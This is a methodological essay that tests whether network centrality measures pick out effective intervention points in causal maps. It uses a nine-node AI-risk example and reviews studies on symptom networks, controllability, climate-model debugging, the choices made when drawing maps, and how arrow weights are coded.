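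The probable reason is that estimating the network from data can add links that aren't causal. If two nodes both influence a third, they become correlated once we account for the third, so the estimated network links them even if neither influences the other. In the nine-node example, safety testing and open publication both affect undetected flaws, so they would be linked. Four other pairs would be linked for the same reason, bringing the total from 10 links to 15.

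In a dense system, influential nodes share many effects and so gain many links to one another. A node's eigenvector centrality is higher when its neighbours are well connected, so Dablander and Hinne suggest that the measure passes the extra weight back to the nodes at the start of the causal order. Betweenness and closeness don't do this.

The advantage weakened when they drew the weights from a distribution with a mean of zero. The correlation for eigenvector centrality no longer rose steeply with density. Dablander and Hinne suspect that the effect would reappear in larger systems, but the arithmetic suggests another reason. Before scaling, the part of the link between nodes i and j that comes from their shared effects is

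Σ_k w_ik · w_jk

where the sum covers every node k that both of them influence. If the weights average 0.3 and the two nodes share 20 effects, we should expect a sum of about 20 × 0.3² = 1.8. If the weights average zero, positive and negative products tend to offset each other and the expected sum is zero. Individual sums still vary, but the links between influential nodes are no longer reliably strong.

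Dablander and Hinne tentatively consider positive average weights more realistic, but say that this depends on the field. Maps of AI risk mix hazards with safeguards, so they could be closer to the less favourable case.

The advantage may also be absent in small, sparse systems. In the 15-link version of the nine-node example, with all links weighted equally, undetected flaws and hostile hands have the highest eigenvector scores. Competitive pressure, the most influential node by the simpler standard, ranks second to last, ahead of only government coordination.

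### How much of this applies to drawn maps

Experts who draw a causal map supply the arrow directions that the simulation discarded, so part of the failure doesn't apply to their maps. If the arrows and weights were correct, Dablander and Hinne's simpler standard would be almost trivial to meet. In the nine-node example, summing the absolute weights on each node's outgoing arrows would match it exactly. In other maps, the sum would differ from the standard only where nodes influenced by the same node also influence each other.

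Drawn maps are also usually sparse. The nine-node example has 10 of the 36 arrows that an acyclic map of its size could have, and Murphy and Jones's diagram of school reform has 49 of a possible 870. The strongly negative correlations and most of the advantage of eigenvector centrality appeared only in large, dense systems.

The simulation also gave centrality an advantage by using 5,000 clean observations of every variable. A map of AI risk depends on the opinions of a few experts, who may leave out important causes. If an analyst uses software in a mode that ignores the direction of links, the original problem returns in full.

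### Symptoms that change together

The simulation is directly relevant to psychology, where researchers estimate undirected networks from data. Under the network approach to mental disorders, symptoms cause one another (poor sleep might impair concentration, for example), so treating a central symptom should relieve the others.

Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, tested this idea on 710 male Israeli veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Clinicians filled in one questionnaire and the patients another, each covering 17 symptoms, before and after treatment. For each symptom, the researchers measured how closely its change followed the combined change in the other 16. If central symptoms drive the rest, this association should be strongest for the most central ones.

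The table shows how well different scores predicted the association. Expected influence is the sum of a symptom's link weights, keeping their signs, and predictability is how much of a symptom's variation its neighbours explain. Each cell gives the correlation across all 17 symptoms, then without amnesia, a known outlier among the disorder's symptoms.

| Score | Clinicians' ratings | Patients' ratings |
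|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 / −0.09 | 0.04 / −0.10 |
| Predictability | 0.44 / −0.05 | 0.45 / −0.04 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.19 |
| Average severity | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| How often patients lacked the symptom | −0.86 / −0.69 | −0.84 / −0.61 |

Of the three centrality measures, only expected influence was statistically significant, and only with amnesia included. Amnesia, an unusual symptom, accounted for most of its success. The two scores that need no network did better on both questionnaires, with or without amnesia. One likely reason is that a symptom few patients have can't improve much, so its change can't closely track changes in the other symptoms.

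Three earlier tests used the same procedure and gave mixed results. In a study of 195 bereaved people, all the centrality measures correlated strongly with the association, but with very wide margins of error. Among 244 patients with social anxiety, several measures predicted the association on one questionnaire but not on three others, while symptom frequency predicted it on all four. A study of 306 women with post-traumatic symptoms and substance use disorders found positive but fragile results for strength and predictability.

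The number of nodes limits any test of this kind. With 17 symptoms, the correlation has only 17 points, however many patients take part. Spiller and colleagues calculate that a test needs at least 21 nodes to detect a strong relationship reliably, and at least 64 for a medium one. Testing a centrality measure on a single 20-node map of AI risk would therefore provide very little evidence, even if the true effects were known.

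The procedure can't show causation either. A symptom may change along with the others because it is an effect of them, and none of the treatments in the study targeted only central symptoms. The direct test would be to compare a treatment for central symptoms with one for peripheral symptoms, but according to Spiller and colleagues, nobody had yet done this. The results are therefore stronger evidence that centrality should be checked against a simple benchmark than that symptoms don't cause one another.

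### Control centrality and the World Dynamics model

Engineers also use a network's structure to study whether a system is controllable, meaning that some set of inputs can steer it from any state to any other in finite time. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, applied this idea to simulation models, hoping to replace some of the trial and error in looking for leverage points.

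In a linear system, the levels of the N nodes change according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the levels, A contains the weights (here with the causes in the columns), u lists the inputs, and B shows which nodes receive them. The system is controllable if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N, which means that the inputs can move the system in N independent directions. Since modellers rarely know all the weights, they often use structural controllability instead. It requires only that some choice of non-zero weights makes the system controllable, so the arrows are enough.

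To find the smallest set of nodes that can control everything, the analyst selects as many arrows as possible without any two sharing a starting node or an ending node. Any node that no selected arrow points to needs its own input and belongs in the set. In the nine-node example, the set is government coordination, open publication, emergency response, and either testing or security. The first three need inputs because nothing in the map influences them. The set always includes open publication, which has no effect on the risk, and never includes undetected flaws, which have the largest effect.

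Control centrality scores a node by the number of independent directions in which an input to that node alone could move the system. In an acyclic map, this is the number of nodes on the longest chain of arrows starting at that node. Government coordination scores 5, competitive pressure 4, and testing, security and open publication 3 each. Undetected flaws, hostile hands and emergency response each score 2. The rank correlation between these scores and the nodes' total effects on the catastrophe is −0.74.

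Ignoring the weights also hides effects that cancel out. With the actual weights, open publication would score 2 instead of 3, because its two effects on the catastrophe add up to zero.

Schoenenberger and Tanase tested control centrality on World Dynamics, Jay Forrester's 1971 simulation of the world's population, capital, pollution and natural resources. Their simplified version has 64 nodes and 93 arrows. Fully controlling it would require inputs to 34 nodes (53%), which is more than most governments could manage. But full control means being able to move the system into any state, and preventing one outcome should require far fewer inputs.

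Seven nodes tied for the highest control centrality, at 0.44 of the maximum. Schoenenberger and Tanase picked four of them at random, along with the four lowest-scoring nodes. They raised each of the eight by 10% in a separate simulation and judged the effects on the model's five main quantities by eye. The low-scoring nodes had no effect, while the high-scoring nodes changed the results noticeably. Raising one of them, the normal rate of capital investment, changed population growth from a peak followed by decline to oscillations that gradually die down.

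This is a success, but the test was very easy. The four low-scoring nodes are quality of life, which influences nothing in the model, and three nodes that influence only quality of life. Raising their values therefore could not have changed the population. Any measure that gives dead ends a low score would have passed, including a count of how many nodes each node can reach.

The other 60 nodes have similar scores, between roughly 0.36 and 0.44, and a policymaker would be choosing among these. Nobody tested whether a node at 0.44 matters more than one at 0.38. A better test would raise each of the 64 nodes in turn and correlate the size of the effects with the scores, which requires 64 simulations instead of eight. Schoenenberger and Tanase call their experiment basic and recommend systematic tests on several models. They also note that controllability doesn't measure how far a node would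 have to move, so the necessary change might be impossible in practice.

Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues (2016), in *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems*, applied structural controllability to a map drawn by people rather than to a simulation. Thirteen participants from industry, local authorities and voluntary organisations had drawn a fuzzy cognitive map of the economy of England's Humber region. Moschoyiannis and colleagues chose controllability because different mathematical functions for running the map gave inconsistent results, and the choice of function often affected the results more than changes to the map did.

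The tool used on the map of the Humber economy lists all the smallest sets of controlling nodes, so that people can choose the set they find easiest to influence. But international instability, flood risk and habitat regulations have no incoming arrows in the map, so every set must include all three, and a regional partnership can do very little about international instability. The exercise also doesn't test whether the selected nodes are the right ones, because nobody knows the true effects in the Humber economy.

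### Simulating the diagram instead

An analyst who has only the arrows and signs may make better use of them with a rough simulation than with centrality. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, presented at a system dynamics conference in 2026, describes software that turns a causal loop diagram into a set of simulations. The user labels each node as a stock, which accumulates over time; a flow or auxiliary, which responds to the other nodes; or a constant. The user also chooses the outcome and can specify how far an intervention could move each node.

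The software then draws a strength for each arrow at random, keeping the sign the experts gave it, and simulates the interventions. It repeats this 100 times by default and reports the range of results. An intervention that helps in nearly every run is a good candidate even though nobody knows the true strengths. If the results vary widely, the analyst can see which strengths are most worth measuring.

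A simple version of this calculation works well on the nine-node example. If we keep the signs and draw each strength uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average total effects are 0.5 in size for undetected flaws, hostile hands and emergency response; 0.25 for testing, security and competitive pressure; 0.125 for government coordination; and zero for open publication. Their rank correlation with the true total effects is 0.92. Open publication would lower the risk in some draws and raise it in others, so the direction of its effect depends on strengths nobody has measured.

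*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* also compared its rankings and centrality rankings with those of a model fitted to data, and its own agreed better. This is encouraging, but the comparison favored D2D because the data-driven model used the same diagram and labels, and so shared many of the random simulations' assumptions. If the experts had left out an important cause, both models would have left it out. Still, the result suggests that analysts who have only a diagram can get closer to a full simulation with D2D than with centrality.

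A data-driven model isn't a perfect standard either. The software's worked example is about Alzheimer's disease, and *Simulating the multicausality of Alzheimer's disease with system dynamics* tests a model of the disease with 33 factors and 148 causal links, calibrated with data from two studies. The model's ranking of interventions agreed with 77% of 44 statements based on observational research and 78% of nine based on randomised trials. If each statement had two possible answers, guessing would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time, so most of the support for the model comes from the observational research.

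In that model, better sleep and fewer depressive symptoms had the largest effects on cognitive decline. In an earlier causal loop diagram of the disease, social relationships and physical activity had high centrality, and the researchers suggested them as promising leverage points. Both pairs may be worth acting on, but a funder with money for only one programme would have chosen differently depending on which model they used.

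### Where centrality worked: errors in a climate model

The best result for centrality comes from software. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases*, studied the Community Earth System Model, a climate simulation with about 1.5 million lines of code. An automatic test can detect that the model's output has changed more than it should, but it can't identify the cause. Milroy and colleagues had once spent several months finding the cause of one such change.

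They turned the relevant code into a network of about 100,000 variables, with an arrow from each variable to the ones it helps to compute. Starting from the outputs that had changed most, they traced the arrows backwards, divided that subnetwork into clusters, and selected the variables in each cluster with the highest incoming eigenvector centrality. If an error upstream has altered any of these variables, the search continues among their causes. If none has changed, everything that feeds into them can be ruled out.

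To test the method, the researchers mostly introduced errors themselves, so they knew where each error was. In one case they changed a coefficient from 0.0081328 to 0.0081828. The method narrowed the search to a subnetwork of 4,243 variables. The error had paths to the ten most central variables in its cluster, so checking those ten would have revealed it. But the region was so densely connected that the method couldn't narrow the search much further.

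In another case, Milroy and colleagues replaced the random number generator. None of the ten most central variables in the right cluster was downstream of the change, so the first check would have found no difference. That result would still have ruled out much of the subnetwork, and the second check would have found a difference. In these experiments, they worked out from the paths what a check would detect, without measuring the variables in a running model.

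The researchers did run the climate model for a more direct test. Some processors have a set of instructions called AVX2, which can slightly change how numbers are rounded. Switching it on made the model fail the consistency test in 92% of runs. The researchers grouped the variables into 561 modules, ranked the modules by eigenvector centrality and switched AVX2 off in the top 50.

| Where the researchers switched AVX2 off | Runs failing the consistency test |
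|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92% |
| The 50 largest modules | 86% |
| 50 random modules (average of ten selections) | 83% |
| The 50 most central modules | 8% |
| All modules | 2% |

This test meets almost every condition for a fair test. The ranking came from the code's structure, the researchers measured the outcome by running the model, and they compared centrality with chance and with a simple size-based rule. Intervening in 9% of the modules removed 84 of the 90 percentage points that switching AVX2 off everywhere would have removed.

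Centrality's success could still depend on a single module that causes most of the failures. If only one of the ten random selections included that module, the average failure rate would be about 84%, close to the 83% in the table. Centrality would then have placed one crucial module in the top 50 of 561, which is impressive but less informative than identifying 50 important ones. Testing the modules individually would settle this.

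Centrality suits the task for three reasons. The arrows come from the code, so few connections are missing or false. The test fails if the output differs too much in any direction, so the arrows' signs matter less than they do when the aim is to lower a risk. The developers also care about many outputs together, so a module with influence throughout the network is a sensible target.

A map of AI risk has none of these advantages when the aim is to prevent one catastrophe. The search for errors is more like monitoring than prevention. If a risk team wanted to know whether something had gone wrong anywhere upstream, it could reasonably check the nodes with high incoming centrality, provided the experts had drawn the arrows correctly.

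## How much do rankings depend on who drew the map?

People decide which variables are nodes on a causal map and where the arrows go, whereas the code fixes both in the climate model. Two experts can agree about every causal effect and still draw different maps, for instance if one adds a step between a cause and its effect. If that changes the ranking, then the ranking depends partly on how the map was drawn and not just on the risk.

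### Four choices that change the drawing but not the system

Splitting a link into steps is probably the most common of these choices. Suppose an expert adds a node called "flaws fixed before release" (M) between safety testing and undetected flaws in the nine-node example. Testing increases the number of fixes (+0.625), and fixes reduce undetected flaws (−0.8). The two weights multiply to −0.5, the weight of the arrow they replace, so all eight original total effects on the catastrophe stay the same. The table shows what happens to the path-based scores.

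| Node | Size of total effect | Outgoing paths | Betweenness | Betweenness, counting only paths to the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, undetected flaws | 0.4 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 2.5 |
| M, flaws fixed before release | 0.32 | new: 2 | new: 4 | new: 1 |
| E, emergency response | 0.3 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| T, safety testing | 0.2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 0 |
| H, capability in hostile hands | 0.2 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 3.5 |
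| R, competitive pressure | 0.16 | 6 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 1 → 1 |
| S, security | 0.08 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| G, government coordination | 0.048 | 7 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| O, open publication | 0 | 4 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Competitive pressure originally had two equally short routes to the catastrophe. The new node makes the route through testing one arrow longer, so only the route through security and hostile hands, which the expert did not change, now counts toward betweenness. If we count only paths to the catastrophe, testing's score drops to zero and security's doubles, although testing has two and a half times the effect of security.

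Path counts are even easier to inflate. Four extra steps between open publication and undetected flaws would give open publication eight outgoing paths, one more than government coordination has in the original map, but its total effect would still be zero. Ranking nodes by distance from the catastrophe, the simple rule that did well earlier, also does worse after the single split. Its rank correlation with the total effects of the original eight nodes falls from 0.74 to 0.63.

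Merging near-synonyms has the opposite effect. Suppose the map had started with two boxes for the same thing, "competitive pressure" and "race dynamics", because one expert linked it to testing and another to security. Government coordination eases both. Each box then has a betweenness of 2.5, and testing and security tie for first with 3.5 each. Merging the two boxes puts competitive pressure first with 5, for the same reason that betweenness grew in Marx's map. It also adds the two boxes' total effects, 0.12 and 0.04, but any real policy would have moved both boxes anyway.

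Moving the map's boundary most affects the rankings of nodes at its edges. Government coordination has a betweenness of zero because the map includes none of its causes. If an expert adds one, such as public concern, government coordination's score rises to 6, second only to competitive pressure. If the expert instead adds a consequence of the catastrophe, such as economic collapse, the catastrophe's score rises from zero to the highest on the map.

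Mapmakers also leave out weak arrows to keep a diagram readable. Omitting one may change the system only slightly but still change betweenness scores, as the +0.01 arrow discussed earlier did for two nodes. *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs* (Segarra and Ribeiro, 2014) shows that betweenness is discontinuous in weighted networks, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make a score jump. Degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality are stable by the paper's definition, and the paper proposes a stable version of betweenness.

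Total effects stay the same after a split only if the expert adjusts the weights to match. An expert who habitually gives a moderate influence a weight of 0.5 would put +0.5 and −0.5 on the two new arrows. These multiply to −0.25, which halves the effect of testing. The expert can correct this by checking the product of the weights. Changing the weights would not correct the path counts or standard betweenness, because those measures ignore weights.

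### Five drawings of one obesity problem

In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, Loes Crielaard, Rick Quax and colleagues used a real diagram to test how much such choices matter. They found 29 papers that used network analysis to identify leverage points in these diagrams, 22 of them published between 2021 and 2023. The method is attractive because it needs no data or modelling expertise, the software is simple, and it always produces a ranking. Some of the papers base policy advice on the results, for example on malaria in Accra and outdoor play in nurseries.

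The test began with a simplified version of a published diagram about social norms and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Its two feedback loops connect the BMI that people regard as normal with how much they eat and how active they are. Crielaard and colleagues then redrew the diagram in four ways, each of which a modeller could defend:

- They added the steps by which eating and exercise affect BMI, namely energy intake and energy expenditure, along with the energy the body uses at rest.
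- They added the same steps plus the quantities needed to calculate them, such as age, height and weight.
- They merged eating and exercise into one node, "healthy weight-related behaviour", which turned two loops into one.
- They removed a node for the gap between a person's actual and ideal BMI, because it is just the difference between two other nodes.

The study computed betweenness and closeness for all five diagrams, with and without the direction of the arrows, and compared the rankings of the six factors that appear in every diagram. The rankings differed between diagrams for directed and undirected betweenness and for undirected closeness. Directed and undirected rankings matched in two of the five diagrams for betweenness and in none for closeness.

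One of these changes would have altered the policy advice. In the original diagram, the group's norm ranked above individual BMI on betweenness, but the order reversed after the researchers added the intermediate steps. Prioritizing the norm suggests community-wide campaigns about healthy diets, whereas prioritizing individual BMI suggests helping people one at a time to change what they eat.

Directed closeness was the exception, as its highest-ranked shared factor changed only in the version that merged eating and exercise. Crielaard and colleagues hadn't expected this and suspect it was a coincidence, in which case different redrawings might have favoured another measure. It may partly be because closeness uses the lengths of shortest paths and not the nodes along them. *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) gives this reason for its finding that closeness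 was more robust than betweenness when links were removed. But the same reasoning applies to undirected closeness, which did change, so coincidence remains plausible.

The experiment is small, and some of the redrawings are better evidence than others. Adding the body's energy use at rest also adds a mechanism, since a heavier body burns more, so that version arguably describes a slightly different system. Removing the redundant node is a cleaner test, because a simulation built from that version would have the same equations, and so the same results, as one built from the original. One diagram is enough to show that an analyst can't assume a ranking is stable, though not how often rankings change in general.

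Crielaard and colleagues also list six conflicts between these measures and causal loop diagrams. Analysts often use versions of the measures that leave out the direction of the arrows. The measures also leave out signs and can't show how interventions interact. They rest on the assumptions that influence takes the shortest path, that factors from different domains are interchangeable, and that factors don't overlap.

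Whether a map meets the assumption that its nodes don't overlap depends on how it was drawn. In one example, a diagram has a node for global food marketing and another for special offers in a local supermarket, which arguably overlap. Nobody can intervene on one without affecting the other, so a high rank for just one of them is hard to interpret. A map of AI risk could easily contain both "competitive pressure" and "rushed release schedules". Keeping them separate divides the score between them, but merging them would lose a useful distinction.

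They conclude that using betweenness and closeness in this way is "at best premature and at worst incorrect", and that anyone who does it should at least publish the equations. The practice has continued in other forms, including the eigenvector-based screen that *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems* proposed in 2026.

### Does centrality measure expert attention?

Experts probably don't split and merge nodes at random, so the errors may not average out, even over a large map. People can divide a subject they know well into many parts and name many causes and effects for each, but they tend to give an unfamiliar subject a single node. Centrality scores would then partly measure how much the mapmakers know about each part of the problem.

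Suppose a computer security specialist redraws the nine-node example, replacing "security" with three nodes: access controls, staff vetting and hardware protection. Competitive pressure weakens each of them, and each reduces hostile actors' access to dangerous capability. The specialist gives each one a third of the old effect, so competitive pressure still has a total effect of 0.16, and hostile actors' access still has half the effect of undetected flaws.

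The centrality scores change a lot. Hostile hands and undetected flaws used to tie on both degree and betweenness. Hostile hands now have five arrows and a betweenness of 5, compared with three arrows and a betweenness of 2 for undetected flaws. A specialist in safety testing who divided up testing in the same way would get the reverse. The two specialists would disagree about which of these two factors is more central, even though they agreed completely about the effects of the original factors.

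The evidence that this happens on real maps is indirect. Sharkey's joined networks, described earlier, show only that slightly uneven detail can greatly distort eigenvector scores. Crielaard and colleagues note that health researchers have much more quantitative data about individuals than about their environments. A map built from published studies could therefore show individual behaviour in more detail even if the environment matters more.

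Police records offer a close parallel. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) studies 128 people in an Italian drug trafficking investigation. The police had about 65% of them under surveillance and knew of the rest through their dealings with that group. Investigators were more likely to miss a conversation between two people they weren't monitoring, so the records make those people look less central than they are.

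Readers can rarely check how much a published map was shaped by attention. *Strengthening a weak link* reviewed 72 articles containing causal loop diagrams and found that only 25% fully identified the sources of their links. If an article gives no sources for a node's eight arrows, nobody outside the project can know whether the arrows come from eight studies or from one participant who spoke a lot.

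None of these studies tests the argument directly. A researcher could ask testing specialists and security specialists to map the same risk separately, then check whether each group's map makes its own field more central. This would take little effort and give a much better idea of how large the problem is.

Experts may know more about some factors because those factors are important, just as police presumably monitor the people who seem to matter. Centrality would then contain real information about importance, but that information would come from the experts' judgement about what deserves study. An analyst could get it more directly by asking the experts which factors matter most.

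### When nodes or arrows are missing

Every map also contains mistakes, such as a missing cause or a false arrow. Researchers usually study such mistakes by taking a complete network, adding errors to it and checking how much the ranking changes. The results are moderately reassuring for some measures, though almost all the studies use networks of people.

In 2003, Elizabeth Costenbader and Thomas Valente took random samples from 59 real directed networks and recalculated 11 centrality measures. According to their conclusion, as quoted on the statistics blog Econometric Sense (2012), the scores from the samples mostly correlated well with the true ones, but in some cases the absolute differences were substantial. An analyst could therefore use such scores for a rough ordering, but not to compare two nodes with similar scores.

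Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, added and removed nodes and links in random networks. Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, in much the same way for each centrality measure. It fell less in dense networks for most types of error, but less in sparse networks when links were missing. Drawn causal maps are usually sparse, so by this result a few forgotten arrows should make rankings less inaccurate than they would on a dense map, while false arrows and missing nodes should make them more so.

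The smooth decline in accuracy depends on the errors being random, and its speed depends on the network. Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, removed random nodes from 12 real networks and found that bias generally grew with the share of missing nodes, but at rates that varied by network. So an analyst with a single map can't look up a safe level of error.

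Later work found larger differences between centrality measures. Shvydun tested 16 measures on 113 networks, creating 1,000 versions of each network for each type of change, with 1% to 30% of the links altered. Degree was among the most robust measures. Even with 30% of the links removed, its average rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.78. Most measures based on betweenness were among the most sensitive, both for the full ranking and for the top five nodes.

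Two features of that test limit how far it applies to causal maps. All the networks were undirected, and about 44% showed which film characters share scenes. Shvydun also kept the set of nodes fixed, reasoning that in many networks nodes are easier to observe than links. On a map of AI risk, the mapmaker chooses what counts as a node, and the most serious omission may be a factor that nobody thought of.

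Betweenness isn't always the least robust measure. *Robustness of Network Measures to Link Errors*, a conference abstract about biological networks, reports that it is much more robust than degree when false links are randomly distributed. Robustness evidently depends on both the kind of network and the kind of error, so a ranking of measures by robustness may not hold in every case.

Catlin and colleagues similarly tested Katz centrality by adding possible missing links to the drug trafficking network. Rankings that ignored the timing of contacts were fairly stable until the researchers had altered about 20% of the network. Rankings that accounted for timing were less certain for people who hadn't been under surveillance, which again suggests that rankings are least reliable for the parts of a network that observers watched less closely.

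The 20% figure is probably optimistic for causal maps. The discount was only 0.01, which kept the Katz centrality scores close to degree, a robust measure. The two measures picked the same top ten people. The researchers added no new people, and the formula added all the possible missing links at once, each with a small weight. This spreads the change across the whole network, whereas a real mistake might add one strong link in a critical place.

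A ranking can also stay accurate despite errors that make a forecast badly wrong. *Non-robustness of Diffusion Estimates on Networks with Measurement Error* shows that models of how diseases or technologies spread can greatly underestimate the spread even when the share of missed links is close to zero. A missed link can matter this much if the disease travels along it to a place it wouldn't otherwise have reached. Similarly, an arrow left off a causal map could connect a problem that seemed contained to the catastrophe.

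All these studies also compare a damaged network with the original. Mapmakers have no such original, because their causal map is itself one group's drawing. The experts who drew it may share blind spots, so their omissions could cluster in the same part of the map.

### Would agreement between maps help?

Analysts can check how much a ranking depends on who drew the map by having many people map the same risk independently. If the same node kept ranking first, its position would be unlikely to depend on anyone's drawing habits.

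It is hard to say how often maps currently agree. Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025) write in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* that researchers' maps of the same problem can differ significantly, and that AI tools are inconsistent across platforms, versions and repeated runs. Given the same input, the tools may define the main variables differently or draw different links. Meyer had the same experience when extracting arguments about AI risk.

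Liu and colleagues tested ways of measuring agreement between diagrams, so they don't give a rate of agreement. They had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, generate 2,000 versions of a diagram about population growth and limited resources, deliberately ranging from perfect matches to unrelated diagrams. They compared nine measures of similarity, four for the wording of the nodes and five for the structure. Each measure captured a different aspect of similarity, so they recommend using several.

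To test how much rankings depend on who drew the map, separate groups from different specialities would first have to draw their own maps of AI risk. They would need the same question and definition of the catastrophe, and they shouldn't see each other's drafts. Language models could supply many more maps at little cost. But repeated runs of one model share the same training data and probably the same tendencies, so twenty runs shouldn't count as twenty independent experts.

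The analyst would then have to decide which nodes in different maps are the same, which is the merging problem again. It would be best to match the nodes before calculating any scores, so that nobody can adjust the matches to favour a preferred node, and to repeat the comparison with stricter and looser matching. The centrality measure and its direction settings have to stay the same throughout. The analyst also needs a rule for nodes that appear in only some of the maps, since leaving them out could hide the most original ideas.

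Agreement between maps could fairly easily exceed what chance would produce. If ten maps have the same 20 nodes and the rankings are random, a given node would reach the top five in at least seven maps only about 0.35% of the time. Shared attention is a more serious alternative explanation for agreement. If every group has read the same reports, they may all draw the same topics in detail. The analyst could test for this by splitting and merging nodes within each map while keeping the total effects fixed. If a node stays near the top through these redrawings as well as across groups, uneven detail is a less likely explanation for its rank.

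An analyst with only one map can do this last part immediately by making a few equivalent versions of it, which takes an afternoon. If the top node changes between versions, there is little point in recruiting ten groups to study the ranking further.

Even if the rankings agreed perfectly, they could all be wrong in the same way. If no group draws an arrow into government coordination, its betweenness will be zero in all ten maps, however much it could reduce the risk. Agreement would therefore be a good reason to think a node is central, but the analyst would still need separate evidence that changing it affects the catastrophe.

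## How much do rankings depend on the weights put on the arrows?

Two groups that draw the same arrows can disagree about how strong each one is. That disagreement affects total effects and weighted centrality measures, but not degree, path counts or standard betweenness, which ignore weights. Anyone who uses the measures that depend on weights needs to know where the weights came from and how wrong they could be.

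### Where the numbers come from

Most weights start as words. According to *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making*, participants might rate each influence from "very low" to "very high", and the analyst codes these ratings as 1 to 5, with 0 for no causal relationship. In other projects, participants give numbers directly. In *Participatory modelling for poverty alleviation using fuzzy cognitive maps*, 31 people who ran an Indian anti-poverty programme rated each arrow from 1 to 10, then rated their confidence in that weight from 1 to 5.

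People mean different things by "strong", so some analysts give each word a range instead of a point. In an example from *Creating groups with similar expected behavioural response in randomized controlled trials*, "strong" covers 3 to 5 on a five-point scale and peaks at 4. If 14 of 42 participants call an influence strong and 28 call it very strong, the two ranges get weights of one third and two thirds. *FCMpy* (2021) describes a Python package that works this way. It defines a range for each word, applies the experts' ratings to the ranges, combines the results and reduces them to a single number. If "very strong" peaks at 5, a simple average of the peaks would be (14 × 4 + 28 × 5) ÷ 42 = 4.67. But someone still has to decide that "strong" peaks at 4, and the final number doesn't show how much the participants disagreed.

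Experts can also estimate probabilities. If an expert thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% with serious undetected flaws and 10% without them, other things being equal, the arrow from flaws to catastrophe has a weight of +0.4. Unlike "strong", this number has a definite meaning, although the expert may have little evidence for it.

### Is "strong" three times "weak"?

Coding weak, medium and strong as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between them are equal and that a strong influence is three times as strong as a weak one. The experts only put the influences in order.

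Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to treat such answers as ordinary numbers. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reports that some defend the practice for scores that combine many questions, but that researchers largely agree it is wrong for a single question. An arrow's weight usually comes from a single question, so treating it as an ordinary number is harder to defend.

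A small example shows how the coding can decide a ranking. Three experts rate how strongly emergency response and hostile hands affect the catastrophe.

| Node | Ratings | Average with codes 1, 2, 3 | Average with codes 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | medium, medium, medium | 2 | 3 |
| Capability in hostile hands | weak, weak, strong | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Emergency response ranks first with one coding and second with the other, even though the experts' answers are the same. Survey researchers have the same problem. Liddell and Kruschke argued in 2018 that analysing ordered answers with linear models can distort the size of effects and even reverse differences between groups, as *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024) reports. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) describes similar findings in happiness research, where changing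 the scale can overturn many conclusions.

Using the median would avoid the problem in the table, because "medium" is above "weak" with any sensible coding. The median doesn't help with total effects, which require multiplying weights. If weak, medium and strong are coded as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, two medium arrows in a row (0.25) have more effect than a strong arrow followed by a weak one (0.19). If they are coded as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the order reverses (0.16 against 0.18).

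### Turning strengths into distances

Weighted betweenness needs a further choice. The measure looks for the shortest paths, so it needs a length for each arrow, and a strong influence should count as a short distance. The usual conversion is

length = 1 ÷ strength

where strength is the size of the weight without its sign. In the nine-node example, the route from competitive pressure to the catastrophe through testing then has a length of 1/0.6 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.4 = 6.17, and the route through security has a length of 9.5. Betweenness now counts only the route through testing, which is also the one that carries more of the effect.

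If the analyst forgets the conversion and uses the strengths as lengths, weak arrows become short. The route through testing then has a length of 1.5 and the route through security 1.1, so security gets the credit. The table shows the scores under these and two other conversions, and their rank correlation with total effects on the catastrophe.

| Length of an arrow | R | T | F | S | H | Rank correlation |
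|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every arrow | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 ÷ strength | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.36 |
| −ln(strength) | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 − strength | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Strength, without conversion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.12 |

Testing and security swap places between the second row and the last. The three proper conversions give the same result for those two nodes but not for open publication. The shortest route from open publication to the catastrophe runs through undetected flaws with 1 ÷ strength and through hostile hands with 2 − strength, and the two routes tie with the logarithm. The logarithm has the best justification on a causal map because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying strengths, so the shortest path is the one with the largest effect. Even so, this method leaves out the effects of all the other paths.

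The mistake in the last row is easy to make. According to the manual page *Vertex and edge betweenness centrality* for igraph in the programming language R, the function uses an arrow attribute called "weight" by default and treats it as a distance. An analyst who stores the strengths under that obvious name gets the wrong ranking without choosing any setting. NetworkX ignores weights unless the user names the attribute, but then also treats them as distances. Degree and eigenvector centrality instead need larger numbers for stronger links, so a script that computes them alongside betweenness has to supply the weights in two forms.

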